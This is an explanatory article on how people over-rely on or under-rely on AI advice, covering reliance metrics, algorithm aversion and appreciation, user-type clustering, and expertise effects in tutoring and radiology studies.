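# Over-trust and distrust of the same AI systems within one population

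## What does it mean to trust an AI system too much or too little?

People who use the same AI system often make opposite mistakes. Some accept its output when it is wrong, and others reject it when it is right. Psychologists, engineers and economists have studied both mistakes for decades, first with autopilots and alarms, then with statistical forecasts, and now with chatbots. Much of their disagreement is about words, because "trust" can mean a feeling, a habit of using a system, or good judgement about when to use it.

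Suppose two loan officers at a bank see the same AI recommendation to refuse an application. The first accepts it without opening the file. The second dislikes being told what to do by software and approves the loan, also without opening the file. If the applicant would have defaulted, the first officer made the right decision; otherwise, the second did. But neither did anything to find out which was the case. Over a year of applications, the first officer's errors will all come from following wrong recommendations, and the second's from overriding correct ones.

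### The four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the same definitions and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

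Over-reliance and under-reliance have separate rates. Suppose the bank's system gives every officer 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An officer's over-reliance rate is the share of the 20 wrong recommendations that he follows, and his under-reliance rate is the share of the 80 right ones that he rejects. The officer who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 0%, and these rates are reversed for the officer who dismisses everything. A third officer reads the files and follows 70 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones, so her over-reliance rate is 25% and her under-reliance rate is 12.5%. A fourth reads nothing and follows three recommendations in four at random. On average he follows 60 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so his over-reliance rate is 75% and his under-reliance rate is 25%. The third and fourth officers each follow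 75 recommendations, so a manager who counted only how often officers follow the system's advice could not tell them apart.

The table doesn't show what the user would have decided without the system. A loan officer who had already decided to refuse a loan has not relied on the system when it also recommends refusal. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that a simple count of accepted advice mixes such agreement with real reliance. Researchers usually address this by asking for the user's answer both before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to classify switching from a right answer to wrong advice as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice as under-reliance. The results differ from those of a simple count because mistakes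 the user would have made alone are no longer attributed to the system's influence.

Many decisions are also a matter of degree. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, found that the influence of AI advice is poorly described as either acceptance or rejection. Two general-purpose models given the same information could produce materially different advice, and much of that difference carried over into people's portfolios even when they followed neither recommendation fully. For numerical answers, researchers therefore use a measure called weight on advice, which divides how far a person moves from their first answer by the gap between that answer and the advice. Someone who guesses a man's weight at 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's free-text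 answers are harder to score because they can be partly right or concern questions with no agreed answer.

### Readiness to accept, and the ability to tell

The third officer differs from the fourth in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept advice. An officer who becomes more willing to follow the system without learning when it fails will reject fewer good recommendations but follow more bad ones. Better discrimination can reduce both errors at once.

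*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how trusting an AI too much differs from trusting it too little in practice. It combines ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes, and examines the cases where a person's own answer clashed with the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, keeping their own correct answer in the other 80%. They could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they mostly kept their own answer in both cases.

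The same researchers worked out how often a second person, judging independently of the AI, would have sided with it in these disputes. That person would have done so in 71% of the cases where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This 18-point gap is not much larger than the 14-point gap among people who received the advice, but the second person would have sided with the AI far more often in both kinds of case. This rough comparison suggests that people who have already formed an answer are much less willing to take advice, good or bad, but not much worse at telling the two apart than someone new to the dispute.

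An 80% success rate at resisting wrong advice is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Some of that resistance comes from insight, but a large part comes from stubbornness, which also led these people to reject most of the corrections they were offered.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Parasuraman and Riley named both errors in a 1997 review of how people work with automated equipment. They called over-reliance "misuse", a term that does not imply bad intentions, and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed much disuse to false alarms. They added a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how the remaining human will perform, which can push people into either error. They also noted that large individual differences made it hard to predict who would use automation.

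The term "automation bias" comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. It means a person's tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence. A pilot may follow a wrong automated instruction that his own instruments contradict, or miss a fault because no warning light came on. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases in which people trusted automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. To explain such cases, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech often treats as the same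 thing. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and reliance as what the person then does.

Beliefs about a system shape a person's trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or can judge that setting it up is more trouble than it is worth. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They add a further requirement, resolution, which is how closely trust rises and falls with the system's capability. Someone whose trust hardly changes between a system's best work and its worst has poor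 resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

People also rely on systems that they do not trust. They may want to save time or effort, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, or they may want to offload responsibility. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one case in which participants handed morally sensitive choices to an AI more often than to another person, which suggests the second motive.

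The clearest example of reliance without trust comes from a small interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one by a human and one by an AI. Some explanations were correct, and others contained deliberate errors. At first the explanations had no labels showing their source; later the students saw true labels in one round and swapped labels in another. As they worked, they talked about whom they believed and whom they went to for help.

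The students rated AI low on competence. They said that it hallucinated and reasoned shallowly, and one called it "terrible at math". They thought well of their teaching assistants, who knew the subject and knew where students get stuck. But they used the AI instead, because it was available at two in the morning and asking a teaching assistant meant bothering a busy person and perhaps looking stupid. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to check it in private, admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

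The study covered only eight students from one discipline, so it cannot show how common this pattern is, and it relied on their own accounts of their study habits. It does establish that students can distrust AI and still use it heavily, so a survey answer expressing distrust is not evidence of low use. Heavy use does not establish over-reliance either, because a student who checks every answer may use the system constantly and seldom accept its errors. Irlenbusch makes the general point that use alone does not show whether someone's trust is well calibrated.

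### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known findings about people and algorithms seem to contradict each other, and for some years researchers treated them as rivals.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, while others did not. The model beat the humans in every study, and in the airline task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. But people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to bet on it. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human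 perform had seen the model do better, yet they were still among the least willing to choose it. In one study, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better. Seeing a human err did not put people off the human in the same way. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey compare this to a driver who shrugs off his own bad choice of route but loses faith in a GPS that makes the same mistake.

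In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants who guessed a man's weight from a photograph moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward advice they believed came from an algorithm, but only 30% toward identical advice they believed came from other people. The preference for algorithmic advice held when people predicted pop charts and even romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

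Both findings can be true of the same people, because the experiments tested them at different stages of experience with an algorithm. Logg's participants had seen no track record. Dietvorst's participants who had seen none either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, and aversion appeared after participants had seen it make mistakes. Preferences also depend on whose estimate the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and her colleagues reused one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks without any feedback on performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. In the same office, a new recruit who has never seen the system fail might favour it while a colleague who remembers last month's blunder avoids it, and either of them may prefer it to a co-worker's opinion but still prefer their own to both. Irlenbusch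 similarly concludes from experiments published between 2020 and 2026 that people neither avoid nor defer to algorithms in general.

People can show "appreciation" for an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm averaging 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person picked at random. To be most accurate, the first group should have given the advice a weight of 100% and the second group 50%. They actually gave it 34% and 24%. Participants relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but their under-reliance on the algorithm was also greater. Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat a machine relative to a human, so a person can show either one while relying on the machine too much, too little or the right amount.

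### When distrust is a mistake

Low trust can be justified. An operator who stops responding to an alarm that is nearly always false has correctly learned that it is unreliable, and a person for whom a system works worse than it does for others has good reason to trust it less. Distrust is miscalibrated when it doesn't depend on how well the system performs. The second loan officer would have dismissed the recommendation without looking, whether the system was right 60% of the time or 99%. Rejecting output in this way, solely because it came from an AI, is reflexive distrust.

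One complication is that people who refuse AI on principle are also unmoved by its accuracy. Irlenbusch warns against reading all resistance as irrational aversion, since it can rest on concern for agency or dignity, or on the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Some people value privacy as a right and would withhold their data even if disclosing it did them no harm. Others want to make decisions themselves. In one set of experiments that Irlenbusch discusses, participants underused human and AI agents alike, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Such people may have no false beliefs about the machine and may decline its advice even while agreeing that it is excellent.

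A record of who followed which recommendation counts both people who refuse to use the system on principle and people who distrust it by reflex as under-relying on it, and both may make worse decisions as a result. Telling them apart requires asking what they believe. If the second loan officer says that the system misjudges applicants, and it does not, he is wrong about the system, and evidence might correct him. If he says that applicants are owed a decision by a human being, the system's accuracy does not address his objection, and his mistake, if he has made one, is that he did not read the file.

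## How can average trust look right when individuals err in both directions?

Very different behaviour can produce the same average acceptance rate. If a bank's loan officers accept, on average, 80% of the recommendations from a system that is right 80% of the time, their manager could easily conclude that they trust it about the right amount, even if individual officers don't.

In a hypothetical example, three groups of loan officers use a system that recommends approving or refusing each loan and is right 80% of the time. In the uniform group, every officer accepts 80% of the recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. In the split group, half the officers accept 98% and half accept 62%, again whether the recommendations are right or wrong. In the discerning group, every officer accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. For every 100 recommendations, their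 records look like this.

| | Advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform group** | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Split group: accepting half** | 98 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| **Split group: wary half** | 62 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 42.8 |
| **Split group: average** | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Discerning group** | 80 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The discerning officers make a quarter as many errors as the others. A manager can discover this by checking recommendations against outcomes, since the discerning group has an over-reliance rate of 20% and an under-reliance rate of 5%, while the uniform and split groups both average 80% and 20%. To tell the split group from the uniform one, the manager has to look at how much the officers in each group differ from one another.

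The acceptance rate is least informative when it equals the AI's accuracy, which is also when it looks most reassuring. At that point, the range of accuracy people could have is widest. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers people who follow two-thirds of the advice of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they override. For the loan officers, the range is 60% to 100%.

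### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who want to measure more than acceptance have not settled on one method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies, of which ten take the "traditional" view, ten the "appropriateness" view and two the "dominance" view. Under the traditional view, researchers look only at the advice and the final decision. Under the appropriateness view, they also use the person's answer before seeing the advice, and calculate two scores for each person. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person started right and the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that an ideal user would score 1 on both.

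The dominance view uses the same information but calls a switch from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance" (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). A loan officer who corrects a mistake by following the system's advice therefore counts as relying appropriately in one paper and over-relying in another, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not be comparable.

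Both scores still mix readiness to accept advice with the ability to judge it, since someone who switches more often will raise the first score and lower the second. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory. They treat accepting right advice as a hit (H) and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm (F), and convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve. Discrimination is then

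d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the general leaning, or bias, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Berger and colleagues apply these formulas to cases where the person and the AI disagreed, but the formulas also work for the loan officers. Scoring each officer separately reveals the split. Every officer in the uniform and split groups has a d′ of zero, but c is −0.84 in the uniform group, −2.05 in the accepting half of the split group and −0.31 in the wary half. The discerning officers have a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of −0.40.

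*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the payoff a team loses by following the AI too often or too rarely from the payoff it loses by following the AI in the wrong cases. Its benchmark is the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. The uniform and discerning groups follow the system equally often, so the uniform group's 24 extra errors all come from following it in the wrong cases.

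A measure of appropriate reliance can improve when people simply accept more of an AI's advice, right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, or both. The researchers defined appropriate reliance as making the correct final decision. People who saw only the verdict did so 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who saw everything. The people who saw everything followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). They scored higher because they accepted more advice overall and the AI was usually right.

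### Which half errs more depends on the stakes

If all errors count equally, the wary half of the split group does worse, with 42.8 errors against the accepting half's 21.2. But in many jobs, accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. If it counts five times as much, the accepting half does worse, with a weighted total of 1.6 + 5 × 19.6 = 99.6 against the wary half's 30.4 + 5 × 12.4 = 92.4.

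The ranking flips at a ratio of four. To see why, let *a* be the share of advice that an officer accepts regardless of quality, and let *k* be the cost of accepting wrong advice, relative to a cost of 1 for rejecting right advice. Per 100 recommendations, the officer's errors cost

80(1 − a) + 20ka = 80 + 20(k − 4)a.

When *k* is 4, the last term vanishes and every officer's weighted errors total 80, however much advice they accept. Accepting more advice is better when *k* is below 4 and worse when it is above 4. For a system that is right with probability *p*, the threshold is p/(1 − p), the odds that its advice is right. This is 3 for a system that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more often a system is right, the more serious its errors must be for indiscriminate caution to be worthwhile.

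Officers who cannot tell right advice from wrong should therefore accept every recommendation below the threshold and none above it, rather than match their acceptance rate to the system's accuracy. If both kinds of error cost the same, accepting everything would give the uniform group 20 errors per 100 recommendations instead of 32. In practice a bank would need two thresholds, because wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one rarely cost the same.

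The threshold changes how to read the used-car experiment. Participants who saw everything rejected right advice in 17.0% of all trials, against 24.2% for those who saw only the verdict, but they accepted wrong advice in 16.1% of trials, against 14.1%. If accepting wrong advice did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the interface that showed everything would have been more harmful overall, despite its better score. The rise in accepted wrong advice is too small for this sample to establish firmly, so the exact figure means little, but a buyer who might overpay for a car has reason to care about the possible rise.

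The effect of accepting more AI advice also depends on how accurate people are on their own. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate. These people would have done better by accepting more advice, even if they got no better at judging it. Where people are more accurate than the AI, accepting more advice can make their decisions worse.

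Errors cost the same in total in the split group as in the uniform group, an average of 96 per officer at a ratio of five. Cost changes linearly with acceptance, so spreading officers' acceptance rates evenly around 80% doesn't change the total. But it does change who bears the errors. When the system wrongly recommends refusing a loan, the applicant has a 98% chance of being refused by one officer and a 62% chance by another.

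The total does change if harm is not proportional to the number of errors. Suppose an auditor can catch at most 15 accepted errors per officer for every 100 recommendations. In the uniform group, each officer accepts 16 errors and one gets through. In the split group, 4.6 get through per accepting officer and none per wary officer, an average of 2.3. The total can also change if the two halves respond differently to the same safeguard, for example if a warning affects only the officers who were already wary.

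### Telling a real split from chance

People's measured over-reliance rates will differ by chance even if their true rates are the same. Suppose everyone in an experiment has a true rate of 70%, and each person sees five pieces of wrong advice. Their measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 5). About 17% of these identical people will accept all five pieces and look credulous, while 16% will accept two or fewer and look wary. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points would take 84 pieces of wrong advice per person, which means 420 trials if the AI is right 80% of the time, and few experiments are anywhere near that long.

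Researchers can still estimate how much people really differ by using a hierarchical model. The model treats each person's true rate of accepting advice as a draw from a population, and estimates how widely that population varies after allowing for chance in each record. When a person has an extreme record based on few trials, the model moves the estimate of their rate towards the average. To use the model here, researchers need repeated trials with both right and wrong advice for every person. If the people who accept more right advice also accept more wrong advice, people differ mainly in how readily they accept advice, but if they accept less wrong advice, people differ in how well they tell right advice from wrong.

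Mishra and colleagues fitted a model of this general kind to their used-car data, in which each person made 16 decisions. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, but chance alone would produce about 12, so the spread is not evidence that some people were better at using AI than others. The model estimated the real variation between people at practically zero, although the car being judged mattered a great deal.

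This is evidence against a wide split among these participants. If half of them had accepted 98% of the advice and half 62%, regardless of its quality, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. The evidence against a narrow split is weaker. The model measured correctness, and a person who accepts more advice is correct more often when the AI is right but less often when it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, two users who accept advice regardless of its quality, at rates 20 points apart, will differ by 10 points in accuracy, which is easy to miss in 16 trials. A model with separate terms for each person's response to right and wrong advice would be a better test.

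Researchers who suspect distinct types of user can fit a latent class model, which assumes that the population is a mixture of a few types, each with its own pattern of responses. They compare models with different numbers of types, using statistics that reward a close fit but penalise extra types. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applied a version of this method, latent profile analysis, to survey answers about trust and found six profiles, which appeared in both an exploration sample and a validation sample. This replication makes it unlikely that the profiles are flukes, but it doesn't establish that there are six kinds of people. Several classes can also be the best description of a smooth but lopsided distribution, and a second sample from that distribution would produce them again. The profiles also describe only stated trust, so they don't show how the six groups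 would respond to wrong advice.

### Groups that researchers have found

Studies that group users by their observed or self-reported use of AI have found that the groups differ in more than how much they use it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded 40 freelance developers building web applications with AI tools of their choice, with a time limit of either one or four hours. They used a language model to estimate how many steps each job would have taken without AI, and defined the offloading score as the share of steps saved. A developer who needed 60 steps for a job that would otherwise take 100 would score 0.4. Afterwards, the developers answered ten questions about how their own code worked.

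Developers who offloaded more understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, which is indistinguishable from zero with 40 people. Eleven developers combined moderate-to-high offloading with good recall of their code. Without them the correlation strengthened to −0.440, but some strengthening was inevitable because the researchers had picked out these eleven for not fitting the trend. Five of the eleven said they had used the tool for features they did not know how to build themselves. One described in an interview how they had planned the work back and forth with it. Heavy use may mean something different for people who are using AI to learn. The offloading score does not record whether the AI's advice was right, so it cannot measure over-reliance.

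In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at one American university about how they used language models for academic writing. Strategic users (34.3%) planned their use and checked the output. Instrumental users (30.9%) gave the model limited tasks, such as rephrasing sentences. Dialogic users (30.4%) developed text in conversation with the model, and dependent users (4.5%) handed their writing over to it with little checking.

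The percentages make the boundaries between these types look firmer than they are. Hossain defined the four types before collecting the data, wrote statements describing each one, and assigned students to the type whose statements they endorsed most strongly. A factor analysis, which looks for statements that people answer in similar ways, grouped the instrumental and dialogic statements together, and those two types make up 61% of the sample. The ratings also failed to identify some of the students who refuse AI on principle. About 13% of the students who answered an open question said that they did so, but their ratings resembled those of strategic users who used AI little. All the answers are self-reports, and a student who pastes in text without reading it closely may sincerely believe that she checks it.

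In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed 77 people using a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave wrong information and defended it when challenged. For the article and the trip, the researchers scored each participant's over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in their final answer.

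Liu and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores for each task, which is more informative than an average, but some of the spread must be due to chance. The article summary had eleven planted errors. If every participant had a 50% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The chance spread is probably larger in practice, because someone who pastes in a whole paragraph keeps all its errors at once.

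The researchers then clustered 10- to 60-second segments of the recordings. In the trip-planning task, segments from people with high scores typically contained five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of entire paragraphs. Segments from people with low scores contained one to three, sometimes followed by editing. Because the clusters group behaviour, the same person can show a high-reliance pattern in one task and a low-reliance pattern in another. The scores also measure only over-trust, so a participant who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have received a perfect score for the article and the trip, however much correct information they rejected.

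Research on trust in automated equipment provides more data per person. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people complete 100 surveillance trials with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time, and asked them to rate their trust after every trial. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted the participants into 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's record, 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, and 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. The clustering used only the trust ratings, but the groups also behaved differently, with disbelievers the least likely to follow the detector without checking.

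*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) had already described the same three types, as had Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. This agreement is weaker evidence for the types than it may seem. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, and the 2020 study gave it just two features, how closely a person's trust followed the researchers' model and how high it was on average. With those features, one would expect to find people who fitted the model, people who did not and people whose trust was close to zero. Predicting a person's type in advance is also hard. Chung and Yang's decision tree, which used personal characteristics such as extraversion and neuroticism, was right 70% of the time, but calling everyone in their sample a Bayesian decision maker would have done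 equally well, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type.

### Stable people or shifting states?

If over-reliance is a stable trait, people who over-rely now should also do so later. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) tested this over short periods. Participants applied logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, with help from an AI. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted following an inferior or wrong recommendation as over-reliance, and split participants at the median into over-reliers and the rest.

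In both experiments, with 159 and 316 participants, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. The test statistics imply that roughly 70% of people stayed in the same group, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The underlying tendency is probably more stable than that, since luck in either half moves some people into the other group. These experiments, unlike the used-car experiment, found real differences between users, perhaps because they measured responses to bad advice separately from overall accuracy.

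But the sessions lasted well under an hour and involved a single task, and circumstances could override the tendency. In the first experiment, participants alternated between working with and without a timer. Behaviour in the first five minutes predicted behaviour in the rest of the session only among those who started with the timer. It did not among the others because, once they had experienced time pressure, they kept working quickly even after the timer was gone. The apparent types may partly be habits that people form in the first minutes of a job.

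Other research has found little connection between reliance and lasting traits. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a study of people planning events, general beliefs about AI were related to how often participants asked for its advice. Whether they followed the advice was largely unrelated to those beliefs or to age, gender, education and employment. The researchers suggest that following advice depends more on a judgement made in the moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that a general propensity to trust does not predict reliance, and focuses instead on the trust people report during the task.

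These null results are limited because a noisy measure of reliance will correlate weakly with everything. Suppose true over-reliance rates average 70% and vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each person sees five pieces of wrong advice. A trait whose true correlation with over-reliance is 0.5 would show an observed correlation of only about 0.3. A tendency can also be stable without being related to anything on a questionnaire.

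Distinguishing a person's usual level of trust from their trust at a given moment requires measuring the same people repeatedly. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) does this by splitting each trust rating into the participant's own average and that task's deviation from it. A person's average may also change over months. The students Hossain studied described moving from dependent towards strategic use as they gained experience, so the same survey a year earlier might have put some of them in a different group.

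## Do experts reject advice that novices accept?

General traits such as age and education seem to be poor predictors of who relies on AI, but expertise is more promising. A radiologist who has read mammograms for fifteen years has better grounds for ignoring a wrong suggestion than one who began last month, and she may also be less willing to let software correct her. A common summary of the research is that experts under-rely on AI and novices over-rely on it.

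### Trained tutors and online workers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, reached this conclusion in an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" alone doesn't qualify. After a short training module on effective praise, everyone judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions, which showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted passages, or with both. The researchers fixed GPT-4's accuracy at 80%, so 4 of the 20 verdicts in each condition were wrong. They made the first five correct so that participants wouldn't lose trust in the AI early on.

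The columns for work with AI average the four AI conditions.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Online workers without AI | Online workers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers where GPT-4 was wrong** | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| **Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right** | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| **Right answers overall** | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

Each item had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong where GPT-4 was wrong had agreed with it. Tutors therefore followed about 70% of the wrong verdicts and online workers about 80%, while tutors rejected 18% of the right verdicts and online workers 11%. (Chen and colleagues' own overall figures for over-reliance, 66% and 74%, are lower because they include the condition without AI.)

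Many of the errors counted as over-reliance would have happened without GPT-4's advice, because the items it misjudged were also hard for people, who got more than half of them wrong on their own. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the online workers' by 26.

The tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the online workers, but they were no better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. Signal detection theory, applied to the group averages, gives a discrimination score (d′) of 0.40 for the tutors and 0.41 for the online workers. Both groups had a general leaning (c) towards acceptance, which was stronger among the online workers (−1.03) than the tutors (−0.71).

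For the condition without AI, the same calculation uses how often people's own answers matched the verdicts they had not seen. Discrimination was higher in both groups without AI, at 0.63 and 0.67. Seeing the verdicts made people more willing to agree with GPT-4 but worse at choosing when to agree. These scores are rough because they are calculated from group averages.

The tutors' reluctance made them less accurate because GPT-4 was usually right. For every 100 GPT-4 verdicts, the tutors made 28.4 errors and the online workers made 24.5. Accepting every verdict would have led to 20. But the tutors did better than the online workers if following a wrong verdict does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

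Across both groups, written explanations reduced the share of right verdicts that participants rejected from about 16% to 13%, but raised the share of wrong verdicts they followed from about 72% to 78%. Highlighting had no significant effect on either error. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Participants spent 6 or 7 seconds on an item when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation.

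This experiment probably did not compare experts with novices. The tutors were 18 to 29 years old, with an average age of 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the online workers. The training module may have removed any advantage they had. The online workers were 39 on average and included more men, so age, sex or how the researchers recruited each group could also explain the difference in trust. The experiment does show that people who tutor can be warier of an AI's assessments of tutoring without being any better at the task.

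### Radiologists

Experiments in medical imaging compare people whose experience differs much more. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was right for all 10 mammograms in a training set and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, gives the number of radiologists at each experience level.

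| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, resisted it far better than the others did. But they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

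When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists still gave the wrong grade 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 19% and the very experienced 18%. Unlike the tutors, the most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice without also rejecting more good advice.

Five radiologists are too few to support firm conclusions about experienced radiologists in general. Every reading also came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have misread without one. Some of the gap between the groups may come from a difference in skill that would have appeared without AI.

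*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment comparing readers with different levels of experience. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. All three groups were about equally good at dismissing these features without AI, so they differed in how they responded to it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

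Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper contrast among 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Each case had two versions, one with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one. Residents in their first three years made the correct recommendation in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong (48% for malignant cases). Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, made the correct recommendation in 90.7% of cases with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

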